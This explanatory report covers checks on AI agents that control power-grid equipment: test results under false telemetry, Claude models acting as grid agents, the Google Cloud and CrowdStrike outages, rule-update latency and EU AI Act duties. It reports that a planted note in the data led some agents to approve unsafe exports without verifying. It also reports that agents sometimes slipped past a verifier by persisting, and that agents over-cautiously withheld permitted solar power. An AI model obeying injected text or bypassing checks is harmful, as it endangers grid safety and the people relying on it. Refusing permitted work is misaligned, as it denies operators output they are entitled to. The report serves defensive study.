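A trial is a real action, so it could itself break the limit. In the simulation this never happened when the data were correct, but it happened in 0.1 per cent of trials when the phase records were wrong. Smart meters typically record every 15 or 30 minutes, as Lee and colleagues note, so the operator has to request fresh readings for the check, which takes minutes. That delay is acceptable for solar exports but too long for five-minute generator dispatch, let alone a protective relay. The check also doesn't suit actions that can't be divided, such as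 opening a breaker.

### How the checks performed under false telemetry

Xia ran 1,654 requests on the IEEE 123-bus network, a standard test grid. The simulator hid the true state of the network from the agent and the checks, which makes this a harder test than Rafy's main experiment. Every request would bring the voltage to within 1 per cent of the limit, either above or below it. The requests include cases with correct data, false telemetry (the measurements that equipment sends to the operator) and wrong records.

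The ordinary check works like TwinGridShield, with a fuller model of the grid and tests for bad data. With correct data it performed well, approving only 3 per cent of unsafe requests and rejecting 3 per cent of safe ones. These are the results for false telemetry, based on 147 unsafe requests, alongside the rejections among 148 safe requests with correct data:

| Check | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests rejected |
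|---|---|---|
| Ordinary check | 95% | 3% |
| Ordinary check with a 0.5% safety margin | 71% | 51% |
| Ordinary check with a 1% safety margin | 22% | 100% |
| Comparing the estimate with new readings from the solar units | 94% | 3% |
| Trial release alone | 94% | 3% |
| Independent meters alone | 3.2% | 21% |
| Independent meters and trial release | 3.1% | 22% |

A safety margin worked well against wrong line ratings in Rafy's tests, but it works badly here because an intruder who knows the margin can falsify the data a little more. Querying the solar units again returns the same false answer. The trial release adds almost nothing in these cases because the predicted rise is accurate and only the starting voltage is false.

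The ordinary check approved 83 per cent of the 35 requests that would have caused the more serious breaches, exceeding the limit by more than 0.5 per cent. The independent check approved none, but with so few requests its true approval rate could be several per cent.

These figures also apply to an intruder who controls the data channel for all the solar units. When the intruder controlled only the data from the company making the request, the ordinary check approved 39 per cent of unsafe requests, which is still poor but much better than 95 per cent.

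### What the false rejections cost

Whether rejecting 22 per cent of safe requests is worthwhile depends on how often the data are false. Suppose an operator receives 1,000 near-limit requests a day, 100 of them unsafe. On a day with correct data, the ordinary check rejects 27 safe requests and approves three unsafe ones. The independent check rejects 198 safe requests and can prevent at most those three unsafe approvals, because it runs only after the ordinary check has approved a request. On a day with false telemetry, it reduces unsafe approvals from 95 to three.

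If one unsafe approval is as bad as k needless rejections, and false telemetry affects a share a of all days, the independent check is worth its cost when roughly

a × 92 × k > 171

The check prevents 92 unsafe approvals on a day with false telemetry and causes 171 extra rejections on an ordinary day. With k at 1,000, its benefits outweigh its drawbacks if attacks occur on more than about one day in 540, a threshold that rises to one day in 54 with k at 100. Briefly exceeding a limit by a fraction of a per cent probably does little harm, so an operator worried only about small breaches might reasonably decide against the check.

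The rejections clustered near the limit. With independent meters alone, the check refused 56 per cent of the safe requests within 0.25 per cent of the limit, but only 1 per cent of those between 0.75 and 1 per cent away. Xia therefore suggests using the check only for requests with a small predicted margin. This would save many meter readings, but the predicted margin comes from the estimate that may be false. An intruder who could make a dangerous request look comfortably safe would avoid the check.

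Increasing the number of meters per request from one to 16 cut the share of unsafe requests that the full check approved from 19 to 0.2 per cent. But false rejections rose from 11 to 37 per cent, because every extra meter is another chance for a small measurement error to cross the limit. More accurate meters reduced both kinds of error, though replacing thousands of existing meters would be expensive.

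*Look Before You Leap* (2026), on checking agents' actions before they run, recommends measuring separately how many correct actions get through and how often approved actions are wrong. An operator can then set a minimum level of safety and let through as many actions as that allows. This is sensible, but the paper assumes that nobody is attacking the system. In Xia's tests, the ordinary check appeared to do very well on both measures until the data were false, so an operator should also measure both under attack.

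A set of rules can also improve results overall even if one of them is usually wrong. Reddy and colleagues found that their airline rule on cancellations was right all 161 times it blocked an action, while another rule was right only 5 per cent of the time. Together, the four rules still raised a small model's rate of correctly completed tasks from 29.6 to 42 per cent, because a blocked agent sometimes found a permitted way to finish.

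Agents don't always recover so well. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested two small open models on airline and retail tasks, with the same model proposing and checking each action. The checks caught up to 94 per cent of non-compliant actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks without a breach. They also processed two to three times as much text. Part of the problem was that the software accepted the agent's last proposal by default after three refusals. If an operator copied that design, an agent could get past the check by persisting.

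### Why not improve the estimate?

An alternative to checking the independent meters directly is to add their readings to the state estimator. Xia compared the two methods using the same four readings. Both were set to reject about 10 per cent of safe requests, but on the new cases used for this comparison they rejected between 15 and 18 per cent. Under false telemetry, the estimator approved 31.9 per cent of unsafe requests, while the direct check approved 8.4 per cent.

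The estimator did worse because it finds the voltages that best fit all the data, so the false readings pulled the result towards them. The four meters typically corrected only 16 per cent of the error. In the street example, that would move the estimate from 1.030 to about 1.032. Adding the predicted rise would give 1.041, and the unsafe export would still go ahead.

Giving the solar units' data much less weight in the estimator closed most of the gap, reducing unsafe approvals to 10.4 per cent. The remaining difference from 8.4 per cent could easily be chance. But the operator has to know in advance which data to distrust and adjust the estimator accordingly. The direct check is easier to audit because it needs only one addition and one comparison per meter. When only one company's data were false, however, the adjusted estimator's rate of unsafe approvals was about 8 percentage points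 lower than the direct check's.

### When attackers know how the check works

The attacks so far were aimed at the ordinary check. Xia then designed attacks for each check separately, assuming the intruder knew its rules and which meters it would read. The first version of the independent check approved 87 per cent of unsafe requests. It took the present voltage from independent meters, but it still predicted the rise partly from the solar units' data. False data could make the predicted rise too small, and the trial release did not expose the error.

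The remedy was to base the prediction on the operator's own commands to the units. With this change, the independent check approved 20 per cent of unsafe requests under attacks designed for it. The estimator with the four extra meters approved 78 per cent under attacks designed for it, and the adjusted estimator approved 36 per cent. The independent check approved 1.7 per cent of the larger breaches, compared with 43 per cent for the unadjusted estimator.

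Twenty per cent is the more useful figure for an operator that expects a capable attacker. Even that may be optimistic, because Xia's attacker chose from a fixed set of 18 options and a real one might find a better option. An operator that wants an independent check therefore has to trace every input to its source, including the inputs to the prediction model.

### Wrong records are harder to catch

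The independent check also helped with mistakes in the operator's records, but less reliably. These are the shares of unsafe requests that each check approved:

| What the records have wrong | Ordinary check | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
| The phase a solar unit connects to | 42% | 12% |
| The electrical properties of a side line | 24% | 10% |
| Whether a unit's automatic voltage control is on | 12% | 3% |
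| The setting of a voltage regulator | 14% | 1% |

Phase errors remain the worst because the smart meters are not fully independent of the operator's records. A meter measures voltage correctly, but the operator uses the records to tell which phase the reading belongs to. If they are wrong, the check may compare a correct reading with the prediction for a different circuit. The trial release catches many of these cases because it tests how the voltage responds, though a small trial can produce a change too slight to distinguish from meter error.

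Larger errors in the data can be safer than smaller ones. When the records had a switch in the wrong position, the ordinary check's tests for bad data prevented every unsafe approval. They also blocked every safe request, and would have kept doing so until somebody corrected the records. That is a drawback, but it alerts the operator that something is wrong.

### How Claude models behaved without a check

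Xia also used language models as the agent, namely Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. They could run the estimator and the network model, read smart meters and try a small export before deciding. Each tool's output was labelled with its source. Xia expected agents without a check to make the same mistakes as the ordinary check, because they had the same estimate and network model.

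The agents read the smart meters in 89 to 100 per cent of runs without being told to. When the readings were higher than the estimate, they reduced the export, refused it or passed it to a person. Across 174 unsafe requests with false telemetry, none of their decisions broke the limit. A simple program that relied on the estimate broke it every time.

This caution also led the agents to release only 68 to 76 per cent of the power requested in safe cases, mostly because they approved only part of a request. The simple program combined with the independent check released 96 per cent. So for this narrow decision, an operator might get more solar power from ordinary software and a good check than from a careful agent.

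The agents' checking was also easy to disrupt with a single sentence in the data. When the data included a note from the solar company stating that verification was not required, Haiku approved two unsafe requests without reading a meter. Sonnet approved one after reading twelve meters, all in the wrong place. Opus ignored the note. The three bad approvals were a small share of the 87 unsafe requests.

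Writing the checking procedure into the prompt had mixed results. With the procedure in the prompt, no model approved an unsafe request in full when the telemetry was false. When the phase records were wrong, Haiku's breaches fell from four to one, but Sonnet's rose from one to four and Opus's from none to two, each out of 23 unsafe requests. These changes are small enough to be due to chance. The written procedure was simpler than the real check, and an agent could follow it exactly and still approve an unsafe export.

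### Voluntary and mandatory checking

Xia then applied the independent check to decisions the agents had already made without it. In 330 paired executions of unsafe requests, the check reduced breaches from eight to one and added none. A difference this large would be unlikely by chance, but the 330 executions came from only 52 distinct cases. The agents also never received the refusals, so the test can't show how they would have reacted. Some might have found a safer request, and others might have kept trying.

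Another experiment gave Haiku and Sonnet the independent check as a tool. In the voluntary version, the simulated grid carried out whatever the agent submitted. In the mandatory version, it carried out an approval only if the checker had issued a token for that exact export. Each model had 298 runs per version, 164 of them with unsafe requests.

| | Runs that used the checker | Breaches among 164 unsafe requests |
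|---|---|---|
| Haiku, voluntary | 93% | 10 |
| Haiku, mandatory | almost 100% | 12 |
| Sonnet, voluntary | 100% | 11 |
| Sonnet, mandatory | 100% | 14 |
| Program that never checks, voluntary | 0% | 72 |
| Program that never checks, mandatory | 0% | 0 |

Making the check mandatory did not reduce breaches by the Claude models. Breaches rose slightly, but the increases could be chance. The models already used the checker nearly every time, and almost all the breaches were exports that it had wrongly approved, mostly because of phase errors. Requiring the models to use the checker doesn't correct its mistakes. The amount of safe power released also fell, by 5 percentage points for Haiku and 2 for Sonnet, though these differences could be chance too.

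The program that never checks is an extreme case. Enforcing the requirement removed all 72 of its breaches, but also prevented it from releasing any power, because it never obtained a token.

An operator may still need enforcement after seeing its agent check carefully for months, because the agent might check less often after the vendor's next unannounced update. The tests do not rule this out, since they covered only three models from one developer, on 4 and 5 November 2026, with 50 cases for each condition and attackers who did not adapt to the agents' habits. A required token would prevent the agent from skipping the check. The remaining errors would call for better phase records, a second meter reading or a larger trial.

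## A policy update that took down Google Cloud

A mandatory token stops an agent from skipping its check, but it also blocks every action while the check is down. Google Cloud's customers had this problem on 12 June 2025, when a faulty policy record crashed a program called Service Control in every region. Service Control checks each request that customers send through Google's application programming interfaces (APIs) against policy. The incident did not involve AI agents, but an operator that governs its agents from a central rule store could have the same kind of failure.

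### A fault that waited two weeks

The outage disrupted checkout and payments at Ventrata, a Google Cloud customer, whose *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's full incident report. Service Control runs separately in each region and reads its policies from that region's database. The policies include quotas, which cap how much of a service a customer may use. Because quotas apply worldwide, Google copied each change to all the regional databases almost instantly.

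On 29 May, Google added new quota checks to Service Control and released the code region by region. The code ran only if a policy required it, and none did yet, so it reached every region without ever running. If a field it needed was blank, the code would crash the whole program instead of reporting an error.

At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a policy change with unintended blank fields entered the databases and reached every region within seconds. Service Control read the blank fields, crashed, restarted and crashed again. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (2025) describes the May release as "staging land mines across regions". That staged release had tested only whether the new program still performed its existing functions.

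A feature flag would probably have exposed the fault, because it keeps new code switched off until engineers enable it, first for a few internal projects and then for one region at a time. Google's engineers did not use one, though they did include a "red button" to turn the new code off in an emergency. Congdon (2025), in *When Red Buttons Arent Enough*, leans towards a lapse by one person or team, who either didn't realize that the gradual release never ran the code or trusted the red button too much. BTW Media calls the failure architectural. Both may be right, but the architecture determined how large the outage was. Somebody will forget a flag again, and if policy data had spread one region at a time, this mistake might have taken down only one region.

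### Recovery by region

The regional times in this table come from Google's preliminary notice, which TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* (2025) reproduces. The earlier times are approximate.

| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:45 | The policy change spreads and Service Control starts crashing |
| 10:47 | Engineers are investigating |
| 10:55 | They have found the cause |
| 11:10 | The red button is ready to roll out |
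| 11:25 | The rollout is complete, and the smaller regions start to recover |
| 12:48 | Google has the problem under control everywhere except us-central1 |
| 13:49 | Google marks the end of the main outage |

Engineers found the cause in ten minutes but needed another 30 to apply the red button, a remedy they had prepared in advance, because it was itself a change that Google had to roll out. An operator with a similar switch should use a drill to measure how long it takes to work.

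One of the larger regions, us-central1, took longest to recover. As the copies of Service Control restarted there, they all accessed the same database at once and overloaded it. Programs usually avoid this with randomized exponential backoff, waiting a random time before each retry, with the possible wait growing after each failure. Service Control lacked this, so engineers had to slow the restarts themselves and send some of the load to other databases. Some products took even longer to recover, and Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025) puts the whole incident at 7 hours 27 minutes.

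According to BTW Media, customers' running systems mostly kept working, but customers had trouble inspecting, changing or restarting them. A power company whose agents lost their policy check would be in a similar position, with its generators running at their last settings. Google's public status page also went down, so Google didn't post its first notice until about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers' monitoring ran on Google Cloud and failed too. An alarm that warns staff about a broken check therefore has to run on separate systems.

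Google froze changes to Service Control and promised longer-term fixes. It would roll out global data gradually, leaving time to detect problems, even where the business wants a change to apply everywhere immediately. It would put all changes to critical programs behind flags that are off by default. It would also split Service Control into isolated parts that fail open, so that requests still go through when one check fails.

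### CrowdStrike's faulty file

A year earlier, the security company CrowdStrike had made a similar mistake that was much harder to repair. Its Falcon software runs in the kernel of customers' Windows computers, where it can block malicious programs inline. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that new versions of Falcon went first to the company's own computers and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. New detection rules, which were meant to keep up with attackers, did not go through these stages. CrowdStrike classed them as configuration data rather than code.

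CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a type of rule, introduced in February 2024, that had 21 input fields when the program supplied only 20 values. The tests and the first four rules accepted anything in the last field, so the program never tried to read it. On 19 July, a new rule required a specific value there. CrowdStrike's validation tool passed the rule because the tool was also built for 21 inputs, much as a check can approve a bad export when it uses the same false voltage as the agent. When the program tried to read the missing 21st value, Windows crashed.

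The file was live for 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that it affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1 per cent of the total. Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair those that had already crashed. About 99 per cent of Falcon installations were back online by 29 July, ten days later.

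*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports on scans of the internet connections of 2,232 US hospitals, which found disruption at 759. The researchers identified 239 affected services that patients or their care depended on directly, including fetal monitoring and access to scans and health records. Someone had to repair each computer directly. Among the hospitals whose networks the researchers timed, 58 per cent recovered within six hours, but about 8 per cent took more than two days. Scans from outside can't show whether staff had a workaround or whether any patient came to harm.

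Delta Air Lines cancelled 7,000 flights in five days, disrupting travel for 1.3 million customers, according to Cybersecurity Dive. It expected to lose $380 million in revenue and pay about $170 million in extra costs, but save $50 million on fuel. Fortune (2024) reports that United cancelled nearly 1,500 flights. The gap between two large airlines suggests that the damage depended heavily on how well each could recover.

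By August 2024, CrowdStrike had begun releasing its rules in stages. A new rule goes first to a small "canary" group and then to wider groups, with a pause at each stage to check for crashes and false alarms. Customers can choose where and when the rules arrive. A hospital could update its office computers first and its fetal monitors last, though the monitors would then go longer without protection against a new attack. CrowdStrike also made the program check that a value exists before reading it, which would have prevented this crash even without the stages.

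### What update latency consists of

Google and CrowdStrike had both made it very quick to distribute a new rule, and had given themselves little time to notice a bad one. For an operator's agents, update latency is the sum of six parts:

U = D + W + T + S + P + C

D is the time to decide on a change, W to write it, T to test it and S to release it in stages. P is the wait until a decision point next asks for new rules, and C is the time until cached decisions expire. These invented figures compare a tighter ramp limit for generator 4 with an order to cut off one agent:

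| Part | New ramp limit | Cutting off an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding | 24 hours | 5 minutes |
| Writing | 2 hours | None, because the order has a fixed form |
| Testing | 4 hours | None, because staff test the mechanism beforehand |
| Staged release | 24 hours | None |
| Polling | Up to 2 minutes | A few seconds |
| Cached decisions | Up to 5 minutes | None, because the order clears them |

The new limit takes up to 54 hours and 7 minutes to go into effect, and nearly all of that time passes before the last two steps. Faster distribution would therefore save little time. An operator in a hurry would have to shorten the decision, the tests or the staged release.

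Open Policy Agent (OPA), an open-source decision point, shows how rules can be distributed in practice. Open Policy Agent's *Bundles* describes how OPA downloads a package of rules and data, called a bundle, from a server and applies it without restarting. In the sample settings in Open Policy Agent's *Configuration*, OPA checks for a new bundle every 60 to 120 seconds. It can also avoid most of that wait by using long polling, in which the server holds the request open until it has a new bundle or the request times out.

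If a bundle lacks a required valid signature, OPA rejects it, reports an error and keeps using the old one. OPA can also save the current bundle to disk so it can restart while the server is unreachable. Both features keep the check running, but they also mean an isolated decision point could apply an old rule indefinitely. An operator should therefore set a maximum age for rules and decide what happens when a rule exceeds it.

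### Seven minutes under the old rule

Suppose a decision point checks for new rules every two minutes, and an enforcement point reuses each decision for five minutes. At noon, just after the decision point has checked, engineers publish a rule that bars an agent from generator 4. The decision point applies the old rule until 12:02. If the enforcement point requests a decision just before then, it can reuse the approval until 12:07. An agent that makes 10 calls a minute could make 70 calls under the old rule in those seven minutes.

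This is the worst case. On average, the next poll comes after one minute and the cached answer lasts another two and a half, which allows 35 calls. The cache matters only if one stored answer covers all the calls. If every call needs a fresh decision, at most 20 get through.

Seven minutes is far shorter than the years between power-grid audits, but 70 switching commands could do a lot of damage. The operator can remove the cache delay by marking each stored answer with the version of the rules behind it and discarding the answer when the version changes. The enforcement points must still be notified of the new version, and if hundreds of them discard their answers together, they will query the decision point at once, as the restarting programs did in us-central1. A random delay of a few seconds would spread the load.

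### Trial runs, versions and rollback

Before a new rule takes effect, engineers can run it on real requests and only log its decisions, while the old rule still decides what goes ahead. Suppose the old limit for generator 4 refuses 6 of 200 requests in a day and the new one would have refused 31. Engineers can examine the 25 extra refusals before any of them affects the plant. The new rule needs to run in a separate process during the trial, because a bug like Google's could otherwise crash the real check even when the new rule's decisions are only logged.

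A short trial can miss rare cases. If a new rule mishandles one request in 1,000, a one-day trial of 200 requests has about an 18 per cent chance (1 − 0.999^200) of including such a request. Reaching 95 per cent would take 15 days. Engineers should therefore add artificial requests that use every field and every branch of the rule. CrowdStrike now does something similar by testing each field with a specific value. A trial also can't show how the agent would respond to the extra refusals, because the agent never receives them.

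Each version of the rules needs an identifier, which OPA calls a revision. The identifier helps auditors and lets staff find any enforcement point that an update missed, like the eighth server at Knight Capital.

Versioning lets operators roll back to the previous rules, but the restored rules have to go through the same polling and caches. In the example above, a rollback could take another seven minutes. A central rollback also may not reach a machine that has crashed, as CrowdStrike found. OPA's saved copy might not help either, since it is the most recently activated bundle and could be the cause of the crash. An enforcement point should keep an older version that is known to work and return to it automatically after repeated crashes.

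The old rules may also be dangerous. If engineers reduced generator 4's ramp limit because they had found a crack in the turbine, restoring the old limit would endanger the turbine. Instead, they could set the enforcement point to refuse all changes to that generator until they correct the new rule.

### A fast path for cutting off an agent

An order to revoke an agent's access can reasonably skip the staged release because it only removes permission. The operator can keep a list of suspended agents as data, separate from the rules, and have the decision point check it first, much as the Open Agent Passport does.

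OPA's delta bundles are suitable because they send only the changes to the data. With long polling, a delta bundle can arrive without the usual wait. If the bundle takes two seconds to arrive and the enforcement point clears its cache, an agent that makes a call every six seconds gets at most one more call through, compared with 70 in the earlier example.

OPA does not support signatures on delta bundles, so the operator has to protect the channel in some other way. OPA also doesn't save delta bundles to disk, so if it restarts while the server is unreachable, it may load an older bundle in which the agent still has access. The operator should follow each urgent order with a full, signed bundle that contains the same change.

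An empty list of changes in a delta bundle deletes all the data in OPA's memory. If the data is a list of suspended agents, they might all regain access, and if it is a list of permitted agents, they would all lose access. Google's outage also began with blank fields in data that spread almost instantly. A fast path is safer if it accepts only an order that names a single agent and rejects anything blank. Suspending many agents at once could require a second person's approval.

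Revocation does not undo what the agent has already started. Staff also have to cancel approved commands that have not yet run, and someone has to take over from the agent. Stopping an agent halfway through a switching plan may leave the grid in a weaker state than either finishing the plan or never starting it.

### What to do when the check gives no answer

Google's plan to fail open is sensible for quota checks. Letting customers exceed their quotas for 40 minutes would probably do little harm compared with a worldwide outage. But Google's checks also establish whether each request is authorized, and failing open there would let unauthorized requests through. Operators have to choose between failing open and failing closed separately for each kind of check and each kind of action.

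Let p be the chance that an unchecked action breaks a rule, B the harm if it does, and O the harm from stopping a permissible action. Failing open does less harm on average when

p × B < (1 − p) × O

This table uses invented units of harm and assumes that p is 1 per cent:

| Action | B | O | Average harm if open | Average harm if closed | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading line flows | 5 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.99 | Open |
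| Changing generator 4's setpoint | 500 | 1 | 5 | 0.99 | Closed |
| Cutting off some customers to prevent a blackout | 500 | 1,000 | 5 | 990 | Open |

Reading can do harm too, because a leaked patient record can't be recalled. A hospital would therefore probably fail closed for an agent that handles confidential files and let doctors read them by another route. Blocking a new setpoint normally leaves the generator at its old one, which is acceptable for a few minutes. That becomes less acceptable as demand changes, and conventional automation or staff should then take control.

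The calculation for the emergency action assumes that the check fails by accident. An intruder who can crash the check may do so just before sending a harmful command, in which case p is close to 100 per cent. An emergency exception should therefore cover only a short list of actions with fixed limits, such as cutting off no more than 5 per cent of demand. Even with these limits, it is better to give the exception to staff and conventional controllers than to a language model, which is too slow for most cascades.

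Failing open also doesn't help when a check is running but returns the wrong result. On 20 October 2026, a Google data centre in the UK lost its main electricity supply while a second supply was disconnected for repairs. According to Google Cloud, the controller for the backup generators detected voltage on the far side of the open breaker, treated the second supply as healthy and did not start the generators. Because of the same reading, the controller also blocked staff from transferring the load remotely. The batteries ran out about seven minutes after the failure, and power from a standby supply began to return 54 minutes later.

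Google corrected the controller so that it also checks whether the breaker is closed. It rewrote the emergency procedure to include starting the generators and switching supplies by hand before the batteries run out, and staff now practise the procedure twice per shift. Staff who oversee agents need a similar manual way to override a mistaken refusal. The override should use separate credentials that no agent can access and record each use, so that someone can check whether staff are using it for emergencies or to avoid an inconvenient rule.

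## What EU law and official guidance require before and after an action

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, will soon require that people can overrule or stop a "high-risk" AI system, with a manual override like the one Google's staff now practise. It also adds duties on testing, record-keeping and reporting. Whether these requirements apply to a grid operator's agent depends largely on the meaning of "safety component", which the EU changed in July 2026.

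### Which agents count as high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device (Article 6(1)), or because its use is listed in Annex III (Article 6(2)). Point 2 of that list covers systems intended as safety components in the running of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Point 2 doesn't cover hospitals or stock markets. Other entries cover a few of their systems, such as software that sorts emergency patients, but no entry covers an agent that trades shares.

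Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, a component counts as a safety component if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI that serves only efficiency, automation or convenience does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The provider determines the intended purpose. A provider is a company that develops the system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name, so an operator that builds its own agent is also a provider.

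| Agent | Is its purpose safety? | Would its failure endanger people or property? | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relieves overloaded lines | Yes | Yes | Very probably |
| Adjusts generator 4 to save fuel | No | Depends on the other protection | Unclear |
| Summarizes yesterday's alarms | No | Hardly | Probably not |

The second agent is harder to classify. Its provider could argue that a failure endangers nothing because the generator's own controller keeps the machine within its limits whatever the agent does. A regulator could reply that the controller has no information about a line forty kilometres away. The provider could also point out that Annex III covers systems *intended* as safety components, and say that it never intended this agent as one. If the first argument succeeds, good independent protection could take an agent out of the high-risk class, and the Act would then not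 require anyone to keep that protection in place.

Article 6(3) exempts a listed system from the high-risk classification if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only prepares material for a person's decision. The provider must still document its reasoning and register the system.

### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Annex III list and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products. They were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, and guides written before July still give that date. The European Union postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities that companies would rely on were not ready. The vote was 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

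The Omnibus did not postpone the rules on monitoring after sale and incident reporting, which are in a different chapter. But these rules apply mainly to high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems start only in December 2027, so the monitoring and reporting rules probably have little effect on infrastructure agents until then.

Systems already on the market by that date are exempt until their design changes significantly (Article 111(2)). Once one unit is on the market, later units of the same type and model are also exempt, so a vendor that sells its first copy in November 2027 could keep selling the same design for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

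As with NERC's standard, operators and vendors may disagree about whether a new language model counts as such a change. It usually should, but a vendor that wants to keep its system free of the new duties would have a reason to call the update maintenance.

### The duties, sorted by when they apply

None of the Act's duties expressly requires a check on every action. Some of them still need a control in place before the agent acts, while others only need good records:

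| Duty | Articles | Control needed |
|---|---|---|
| Withstand faults and attacks | 15 | Before |
| Assess the system again after a substantial modification | 43(4) | Before |
| Identify and reduce risks | 9 | Both |
| Record events automatically | 12 | Both |
| Let people oversee, overrule and stop the system | 14, 26(2) | Both |
| Follow the instructions, monitor use and suspend it if necessary | 26(1), 26(5) | Both |
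| Keep the logs | 19, 26(6) | Afterwards |
| Monitor performance after sale | 72 | Afterwards |
| Report serious incidents | 73 | Afterwards |

Article 15 requires the system to be resilient to errors and faults, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. The system must also resist outsiders who try to change its behaviour, which would include someone who plants instructions in a maintenance ticket. An audit can reveal that this protection was missing, but only after it was needed.

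Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must assess whether it meets the Act's requirements. For infrastructure, the provider does this without an outside inspector. It must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, a change that the first assessment did not plan for and that affects compliance or the system's purpose. This rule covers the AI system's own behaviour, so it could apply to the silent model update at generator 4, which NERC's configuration standard would probably miss.

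If the operator built the agent on a rented model, Article 25(4) requires a written agreement with the supplier about the information and technical access that the operator needs to comply. The operator would be wise to have the agreement require notice of every new model. The Omnibus made breaches of this article punishable by fines. But an operator that buys an ordinary office agent and connects it to generator 4 may become the provider of a high-risk system, and the vendor does not have to hand over its documentation if it had clearly ruled out such use.

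Risk management under Article 9 continues for as long as the system is in use. The provider tests the system against metrics chosen beforehand, removes what risks it can through design, adds controls for the rest, and updates this work as data come in from use. An inline check is an obvious control for an agent that switches breakers, but the provider may choose a different control if it can show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

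Logging also has two stages, because software must record events as they happen and people read the records later. Both the provider and the deployer (the organization that uses the system) must keep the logs they control for at least six months. If they keep them only for that minimum, an auditor who comes every three years, as NERC's often do, could find that most of the logs no longer exist.

Under Article 14, staff must be able to disregard or reverse the system's output and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. They don't have to approve each action. The Act's rule that two people must confirm a result applies only to remote biometric identification. A breaker opens before anyone can press a button, so people have to oversee that action beforehand, by setting a limit or approving it. The Act also requires that staff be able to remain aware of the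 tendency to trust a machine too much. That awareness is worthwhile, but people who have it may still approve a bad command.

The deployer must follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. If the deployer has reason to think the system is dangerous even when used as instructed, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use. Suspension prevents only later actions, so it works best when the deployer can cut off an agent quickly.

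Article 72 then requires the provider to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on this, including a template, which leaves providers three months before the main duties begin.

Serious incidents have separate deadlines, counted from when the provider or deployer becomes aware of them:

- Two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
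- Ten days for a death.
- Fifteen days for other serious incidents, such as serious damage to property.

These are outer limits, because the provider must report as soon as it establishes a probable link to the AI system. It can send an incomplete report first. Since most blackouts end within hours, a provider might argue that they aren't "irreversible" and that the two-day limit doesn't apply. Under Article 73, providers that already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU law report only violations of fundamental rights, so some grid companies may send their other incident reports elsewhere.

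The reports go to national authorities. The European Union excluded infrastructure safety components from its central AI Office's exclusive authority, even when one company makes both the model and the agent.

The reporting duty in Article 73 covers harm but not near misses. Hundreds of ramp-limit breaches that slowly wear out a turbine might never trigger a report, and neither would a sudden rise in refused requests. An operator has to look for both in its own logs.

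### A test for choosing inline checks

Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, proposes a way to decide which requirements belong in an inline check. A requirement is a strong candidate only if it meets four conditions:

1. Software can observe the relevant event before the action takes effect.
2. The rule is determinate enough for software to apply.
3. The operator can tolerate the intervention.
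4. Review afterwards would be too late.

Before applying the test, an engineer rewrites the requirement as seven items:

κ = ⟨a, x, r, φ, δ, ε, o⟩

For example, a deployer must follow the instructions for use (Article 26(1)), which might forbid energizing a line while a crew is registered on it. The actor a is the switching agent, the action x is closing a breaker, and the resource r is line 7. The condition φ is that no crew is registered there. The decision δ is to allow or deny, the evidence ε is a signed log entry, and the owner o is the head of switching operations.

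This rule meets the conditions. The command and the crew register are both available before the breaker closes, and the check takes one lookup and no judgement. A wrong refusal leaves the line out of service a little longer, which the grid can normally tolerate. A review after the breaker has closed can't help an injured worker. If the only record of the crew were a free-text note, the rule would fail the second condition because the check would require judgement.

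Generator 4's ramp limit meets the first three conditions but arguably not the fourth, because turbine wear builds up slowly. Such a simple rule is still easy to check inline, so an operator might add the check anyway.

The duty in Article 9(5) to bring the remaining risk down to an acceptable level doesn't meet the conditions for inline enforcement. That risk comes from thousands of actions together, so it can't be judged from any single command. Software also can't decide how much risk of a blackout a region should accept in return for cheaper power. Later review is usually soon enough, because engineers can follow the trend and tighten the limits. A check that held each action until somebody had decided whether the overall risk was acceptable would stop the agent altogether. Engineers can turn parts of the duty into fixed limits, such as a cap on how much load the agent may disconnect,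 but people have to judge whether those limits are enough.

Koch gets similar results for a purchasing agent. Inline checks suit the rules that only approved vendors may receive orders and that a person must approve purchases above €5,000. Because a requirement to rank suppliers fairly does not suit an inline check, he assigns it to the system's design, periodic audits and human review of exceptions.

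The method is sensible but untested. It comes from a position paper by one independent researcher, who describes the criteria as heuristic. His scoring table omits one of his four conditions, whether the operator can tolerate the intervention. An engineer who used only the table might give a high score to a check that blocks emergency load shedding whenever the decision point is down.

### What the security agencies advise

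The AI Act will bind providers and deployers of high-risk systems, with fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover for most breaches. Two government guidance documents already cover agents in infrastructure, but both are advisory. CISA and its partners state in their December 2025 guidance on operational technology that every action under it is voluntary. The other, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), comes from Australia's national cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. A regulator or a customer can make such advice binding by writing it into a rule or a contract.

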